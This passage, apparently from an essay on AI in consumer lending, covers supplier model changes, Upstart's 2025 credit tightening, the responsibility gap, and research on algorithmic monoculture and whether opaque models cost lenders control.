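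A supplier can also change the model. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) notes that a supplier might add AI features to an old product without the bank noticing the new risks. Under the OCC's framework, examiners ask whether the contract requires advance notice of important changes. A bank can also check for changes by keeping 1,000 old applications and running them through the model every night. If the scores change, someone has changed the system. This works much less well if the supplier adjusts the model regularly, because the scores will keep changing and the bank can't tell a routine update from a mistake.

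The framework also covers whether the bank has the right to monitor, test, restrict or terminate the system. A right to terminate is of little use if the bank has no other way to assess applicants immediately. The bank may have stopped updating its old scorecard, and the people who maintained it may have left. If the bank builds a replacement, it will train the new model on loans that the supplier's model approved, so it will have no repayment records for the applicants that model rejected. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to prepare exit plans for outside technology services that support critical functions. These plans help the bank replace the software, but they don't supply the missing repayment records.

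Suppliers currently bear little of the responsibility. Hsu said in 2024 that most of it fell on the companies that use AI, and proposed dividing it as cloud computing firms and their customers do, according to how much of the service each side runs. *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) reports that the bankers' association has asked instead for voluntary standards and certification for AI suppliers. Certification could spare a small bank some of the work of examining a supplier, but the bank could not rely on it to detect later changes in a certified model's behavior.

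### Upstart's model tightens credit

A change in one supplier's model can alter lending at many institutions at once. Upstart's software assesses borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions, and according to Upstart (2026), more than 90% of the loans involve no human intervention by the company. Upstart regularly recalibrates its underwriting model to its latest estimate of how much the economy is raising defaults. It publishes a simplified version of that estimate as the Upstart Macro Index, where 1.25 means that economic conditions have raised default rates 25% above the company's long-run baseline.

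The index fell from 1.53 in early November 2026 to 1.49 in early December. Suppose an applicant's default risk would be 8.6% in baseline conditions, and a lender multiplies this by the index and applies Nora's 13% cutoff. Her estimated risk is 13.2% in November, so the lender refuses her, and 12.8% in December, so it approves her, although nothing in her file has changed. The November refusal letter would probably list facts from her credit record and not mention the economy. Upstart's real calculation is more complicated, but the index is a close proxy for what goes into it.

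In the third quarter of 2025, Upstart's models cut lending by more than the company had anticipated. Upstart (2025) told investors that the models had reacted to economic signals by approving fewer people and raising interest rates. Applications rose by over 30% from the previous quarter, to more than 2 million, but the share that became loans dropped from 23.9% to 20.6%. Had that share stayed the same, these applications would have produced about 497,000 loans instead of 428,056. Refusals don't account for the whole difference of 69,000, since some people probably turned down an offer at a higher interest rate, and the mix of applicants may have changed as applications rose.

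Upstart could see the change in its routine figures. The macro index had risen slightly in July and August, and the conversion rate fell from 23.9% to 20.6% as a result. The population stability index would have given little warning, because that fall produces a value of only 0.006. Banks normally apply the stability index to scores, where the shift might have been clearer.

Upstart's November results showed investors the size of the shift. Lending was about $2.9 billion, below the $3.3 billion analysts had expected, and the company's shares fell 14.8%, according to Pape in *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals*. Dave Girouard, the chief executive, said the model had been "overreacting" and called the episode a "speed bump", but he said in the results release that the platform was "performing exactly as designed". Both statements can be true if people designed the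 model to be too sensitive. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies called the company's explanation confusing.

Pape's report for American Banker also quotes the chief technology officer, Paul Gu, who said the model was meant to respond "with speed and precision" to economic changes and had tightened lending while certain risk signals were elevated. By his account, the caution was reasonable at the time. Whether it was excessive depends on how many of the people who didn't get loans would have repaid them, and no lender has repayment records for those people.

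Upstart sets and recalibrates the model, so correcting it was Upstart's job. A bank using the platform could presumably have changed its own requirements or stopped using the service, but it could not have corrected the model's assessment of the economy. SR 26-2 advises each bank to consider how its own models depend on one another, but this would not reveal that a hundred other lenders had tightened credit in the same week for the same reason. Better Markets' *Response to Consultation* describes a list of AI risks drawn up by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, as comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". Dependence on a shared supplier also affects applicants, because someone refused by one of these lenders may apply to another and be assessed by the same model.

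## Whether unexplained lending decisions amount to a loss of human control

A bank can follow every step of model risk management and still be unable to explain why it refused Nora. Critics of opaque lending argue that such a bank no longer controls its own decisions. The argument runs as follows:

1. Lenders follow models whose decisions they cannot explain.
2. People who cannot explain a decision cannot judge whether it is right, or correct it if it is wrong.
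3. If nobody can judge or correct a system's decisions, the system controls them.
4. Control over lending therefore passes from people to the system.

Many lenders use models that they can only partly explain. The dispute is mostly about whether people can judge a decision they cannot explain, and what counts as control.

### Where the argument comes from

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a bank whose algorithm recommends which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm never sees an applicant's race, yet the bank's approval rate for black applicants has been falling. In a test with ten applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. Finding out why may be nearly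 impossible if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, but if it is a decision tree, an auditor might discover that it uses addresses in poor areas.

They also imagine that every bank in the world turns down a good applicant and "nobody knows why, and nobody can find out even in principle". They conclude that algorithms with this kind of power should be open to inspection. They also want these algorithms to be predictable, much as judges follow precedent, because people can plan only if they know how the rules will apply to them.

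Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't argue that the bank has lost control, and their example suggests that people can judge decisions they can't explain. Ten test applications are enough to cast serious doubt on the bank's defence, although nobody knows how the algorithm works. The bank could withdraw the algorithm the same day, but repairing it would be harder because the bank wouldn't know which facts were acting as proxies for race.

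The historian Yuval Noah Harari describes a borrower whose bank can give no reason for refusing him except the algorithm's decision. Harari worries that people will lose abilities. In an interview, Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, he says that because we trust Google's algorithm, "we lose the ability to search for information independently". A bank could likewise lose the ability to assess borrowers if it stopped training underwriters. But this could also happen with a readable model, since employees who only read out a scorecard's total get little practice at judging applicants.

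Frank Pasquale's book *The Black Box Society* (2015) is largely about secrecy. Companies collect a great deal of information about people and hide how they use it. On this view, people lose control to the companies that own the algorithms. A lender that keeps a four-line scorecard secret has complete control over its decisions, and its applicants have very little.

### Which powers opacity removes

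Control over lending includes at least four powers, and a lender can lose one without losing the others. The table shows what happens to each if Nora's lender replaces its scorecard with boosted trees.

| Power | What the lender keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim and the cutoff | Managers choose what the model predicts and how much risk to accept | They don't choose which combinations of facts count against people |
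| Knowing why | Staff can test what would have changed the result | They can't give each fact a single, definite share of the score |
| Changing one outcome | An underwriter can approve anyone | She finds it harder to tell which refusals are mistaken |
| Stopping the system | Managers can withdraw the model | They find it harder to tell how serious a fault is |

Opacity directly removes only people's knowledge of how the model decides, but they need that knowledge to use their other powers well. For example, managers can easily keep the model from using an applicant's college. To exclude proxies for college as well, they have to know which combinations of other facts act as proxies.

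Even so, people can correct some decisions they can't explain. In the Credit2B experiment, suppliers improved on the decisions of a neural network they couldn't inspect, because they had information about their customers that the network lacked. The main reason Nora's file doesn't go to an underwriter is the cost of mistaken approvals, which would be the same if her 26% came from a scorecard.

Even with an explanation, people may be unable to judge a lending decision, because a lender with a readable scorecard still doesn't know whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

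A defender of the argument can reply that formal authority isn't enough for control, just as a passenger who can pull the emergency brake isn't driving the train. The comparison fits a manager whose only power is to switch a model off, but the managers at Nora's lender also chose the model's aim, data and cutoff. The reply is stronger when applied to a lender that bought its model and accepted the supplier's settings.

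### The responsibility gap

If nobody controls a decision, it may be unfair to blame anyone for it. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn create this problem. People are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have alternatives to choose from. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible as long as it behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

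A machine that keeps learning while in use doesn't fit this scheme. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise waiting times overall, but that doesn't rule out a particular error. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which isn't realistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

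Nora's lender is in a better position than the lift's manufacturer because banks usually keep an underwriting model fixed between updates, so the model that refuses her is the one they tested. Part of Matthias's argument still applies, because he also describes neural networks as black boxes whose contents people can only infer from tests. Although the lender couldn't have foreseen that its model would misjudge Nora in particular, it could foresee that the model would misjudge some applicants and decided to use it anyway. Matthias allows for this sort of responsibility in a footnote, where he writes that the manufacturer might be to blame for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings.

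Giving up machine learning is also more realistic in lending. Matthias assumes that simpler programs can't do the work, which may be true of exploring another planet. But lenders used scorecards for decades, and going back to them would make decisions somewhat less accurate without ending consumer credit.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap isn't necessarily a problem. Society already accepts some accidents for which nobody is to blame and, as Matthias notes, spreads their costs through taxes and insurance. This is less reassuring for refused borrowers, because no insurance fund compensates Nora if the model was wrong about her, and she bears the whole loss.

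Responsibility also involves more than blame, since a lender may have to pay a fine, answer to a regulator, prevent the next mistake or explain itself to the applicant. American law leaves no gap in liability here, because a lender must give accurate reasons even if it doesn't understand its model. An opaque model most impairs the lender's ability to explain its decision to Nora, and it may have no good explanation for her even if it accepts full responsibility for refusing her.

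Bostrom and Yudkowsky raise the more practical worry that officials may welcome the gap. Bureaucrats already protect themselves by following procedures that spread responsibility across many people, and an apparently impartial algorithm could protect them even better. An employee can help Nora by overriding the model, but if her employer will blame her when an override goes wrong, she has a reason to leave the decision alone.

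### When every lender refuses the same person

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that the greater harm comes from many lenders making the same mistake. Suppose a model gives some people lower scores because of a meaningless coincidence in its training data. The lender loses some good customers, but in Creel and Hellman's view this alone doesn't wrong the people it rejects, because a lender has no duty to applicants to pursue its own profits efficiently. A rejected applicant can try another lender, but if the other lenders use the same model, or train their own on the same data, she may be unable to borrow anywhere. Exclusion on that scale requires a justification, and a coincidence in the data isn't one. Even a model that predicts well might not justify shutting someone out completely.

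Creel and Hellman propose breaking up this uniformity by making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending, a suggestion quoted in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). They also suggest that a lender with several equally good models could choose one at random for each application, so that the same people don't always bear the errors.

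This problem can arise even when scoring is transparent. If every German lender relied on SCHUFA's twelve criteria alone, a person with a low score would know exactly why it was low and still be unable to borrow. This is also a different kind of lost control, because each lender can keep all four powers over its own decisions while nobody has any power over the combined result.

*Algorithmic Pluralism (2023)* includes lending among the fields in which shared algorithms are increasingly common, partly because few organisations can afford to build their own. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure the effect:

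(share of people whom every system fails) / (share expected if the systems failed people independently)

If two lenders each misjudge 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, both will misjudge the same 1% of applicants. If they actually both misjudge 4%, the measure is 4, the actual rate divided by the expected rate. In tests on three datasets, sharing training data reliably increased this ratio, generally more for individuals than for racial groups. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it.

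Commercial systems show the same pattern. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes (2023)* examined three commercial products each for images, speech and text, using eleven datasets in total. In every setting, all three products failed on the same cases more often than chance would predict. Most improvements to a single product did not significantly reduce these shared failures.

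The largest study of real decisions, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), uses records of about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, all screened by the company pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position either recommended them or didn't. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If every model had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with fewer than 1 in 5,000 on the same rough calculation. But only 522 people applied for exactly ten, so that 4% is about 20 people.

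For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what it would be if the companies had decided independently. But the comparison is weakened because the researchers had designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, which removed one of the main reasons for employers to agree about someone.

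Similar models can lead every employer to reject the same person, even when no two employers use the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* simulated 20 firms that each screened job applicants with a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants were rejected by all 20 firms. If the firms had chosen independently, with each accepting a quarter of applicants, the figure would have been 0.3%.

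The two hiring results don't show how many of these rejections were mistakes. Two accurate lenders will both refuse someone who is very likely to default, and it would be strange to call their agreement a harm. When the right answers are known, the 2022 measure deals with this by counting only errors. Lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they refuse, so they can't do the same for them.

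### Would separate models help?

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm shuts more people out. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be unemployed whether employers share a ranking or use 90 different ones. With a shared ranking, once the first employer has hired the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up. Sharing a ranking may change which ten people miss out. They argue that the same applies to credit, because lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt.

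This reply is strong for jobs but fits consumer lending less well. Nora's lender refuses her because her estimated risk is above 13%, not because it has run out of money to lend. Even with money left over, it wouldn't lend to her at an expected loss. Hedden and Raghavan accept that when everyone above a fixed score gets a job, people are more likely to get one under separate algorithms. They set this case aside because it requires the number of jobs to grow. But the number of loans can grow or shrink, as it did when Upstart's model tightened.

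Separate models also have a drawback. Suppose each of five lenders refuses 20% of good borrowers and approves 20% of bad ones. If they share a model, 20% of good borrowers can't get a loan from any of them. If their errors are independent, only 0.03% can't, but 67% of bad borrowers can find a lender that will approve them. The lenders would probably respond by raising interest rates or tightening their cutoffs. Real lenders' errors overlap, so both effects would be smaller.

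Separate models can also produce better decisions overall. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a group of decision-makers can do worse by sharing an algorithm, even one more accurate than any method they would use alone. Separate methods together bring in more information. Hedden and Raghavan reply that someone could average many models into one. In their hiring simulations, this combined model did slightly better than separate models and clearly better than an ordinary shared one. They admit that building it might be impractical, since it could require repeating every decision-maker's work.

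The objection they find perhaps most compelling is that if everyone follows one source of advice and it underrates an option early on, nobody tries that option again, so the mistake persists. Separate groups are more likely to try different options. Lending is particularly exposed to this problem. If one lender in twenty approves people with short credit files and high credit use, it will find out whether they repay, but nobody will find out if all twenty refuse them.

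### Loan officers are opaque too

John Zerilli and colleagues object that critics hold software to a standard that people don't meet. Nobody can inspect a loan officer's brain. She may sincerely say that she refused Nora because of Nora's debts when she was really influenced by Nora's accent or by a bad morning. In a footnote, Matthias similarly describes exams, psychological tests and rituals of introduction as ways of coping with not being able to look into other people's heads. If unexplained decisions mean that people have lost control, then banks had little control over lending when credit managers relied on intuition.

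This is a strong objection to replacing opaque models with loan officers. The credit managers who turned women away could always give a reason. But the objection doesn't apply to the comparison with scorecards, because a lender that moves from a scorecard to boosted trees loses knowledge it used to have, however opaque its earlier loan officers were.

Defenders of the argument can also question the comparison with a single officer. Lenders have long controlled lending through written policies and layers of approval, partly because they didn't trust individual judgment. A supervisor can check whether an officer followed the policy without knowing what she was thinking. When a model learns its rules from past loans, nobody has debated those rules beforehand or written them down for a supervisor to check.

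An applicant can also argue with an officer. If Nora explains that the late payment belongs to someone else, the officer can take this into account at once, whereas the model can use it only if someone changes the data. But this helps her only if the lender lets her speak to someone with the authority to act, rather than to an employee like Carol Beer, who only relays the computer's decision.

The defenders have a better argument based on scale. A thousand loan officers have different prejudices, so an applicant whom one of them dislikes for no good reason may do well with the next, whereas a single model makes the same mistake every time. The advantage of having many officers shrinks if they share a prejudice, as credit managers did about women.

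### Testing and switching off

Models are also much easier to test than people. A researcher can put thousands of altered applications through a model, as in the tests of language models, but a loan officer would remember the previous application, get tired or realise that someone was testing her. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2020 that algorithms can therefore make discrimination easier to detect. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single shared algorithm makes it easier still, because the results don't depend on complicated interactions among many systems.

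The pymetrics study used such testing to measure job applicants' risk of getting no recommendation, and nobody had to understand the models to do it. The company ran 939 real applicants through 495 of its models, which produced about 465,000 decisions, more than any group of recruiters could have made. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. Bommasani and colleagues then simulated applicants applying for more jobs than they really had, but only jobs that attracted similar applicants. The simulated applicants needed 25 applications to reduce their risk of getting no recommendation to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had judged independently.

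This is the best evidence against the claim that people can't judge what they can't explain. But it works for patterns, and the result depends on how testers look for them. Across all positions, pymetrics' models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a gap too small to prompt scrutiny under the usual American standard. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of the positions they could test failed that standard for Black applicants. Those positions had received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. An earlier study by pymetrics researchers had used combined figures and found no such problem.

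Testing also requires access. The researchers could run these tests because pymetrics agreed to share its data and rerun its models, but a refused borrower has no such agreement with her lender. Even with full access, the tests couldn't show whether the lender was wrong to refuse Nora.

The last objection is that lenders can switch a model off whenever they like. A set of decision trees can't stop them, so saying that the trees are in charge seems exaggerated. Defenders reply that lenders have little control if switching off is too expensive or they don't know when to do it. Keeping an older model ready makes switching off cheaper, but a bank still can't tell when it should, because mistaken refusals don't show up as losses in its accounts. If only one lender switches off a shared model, the effect is also limited, since the others will go on refusing the same people.
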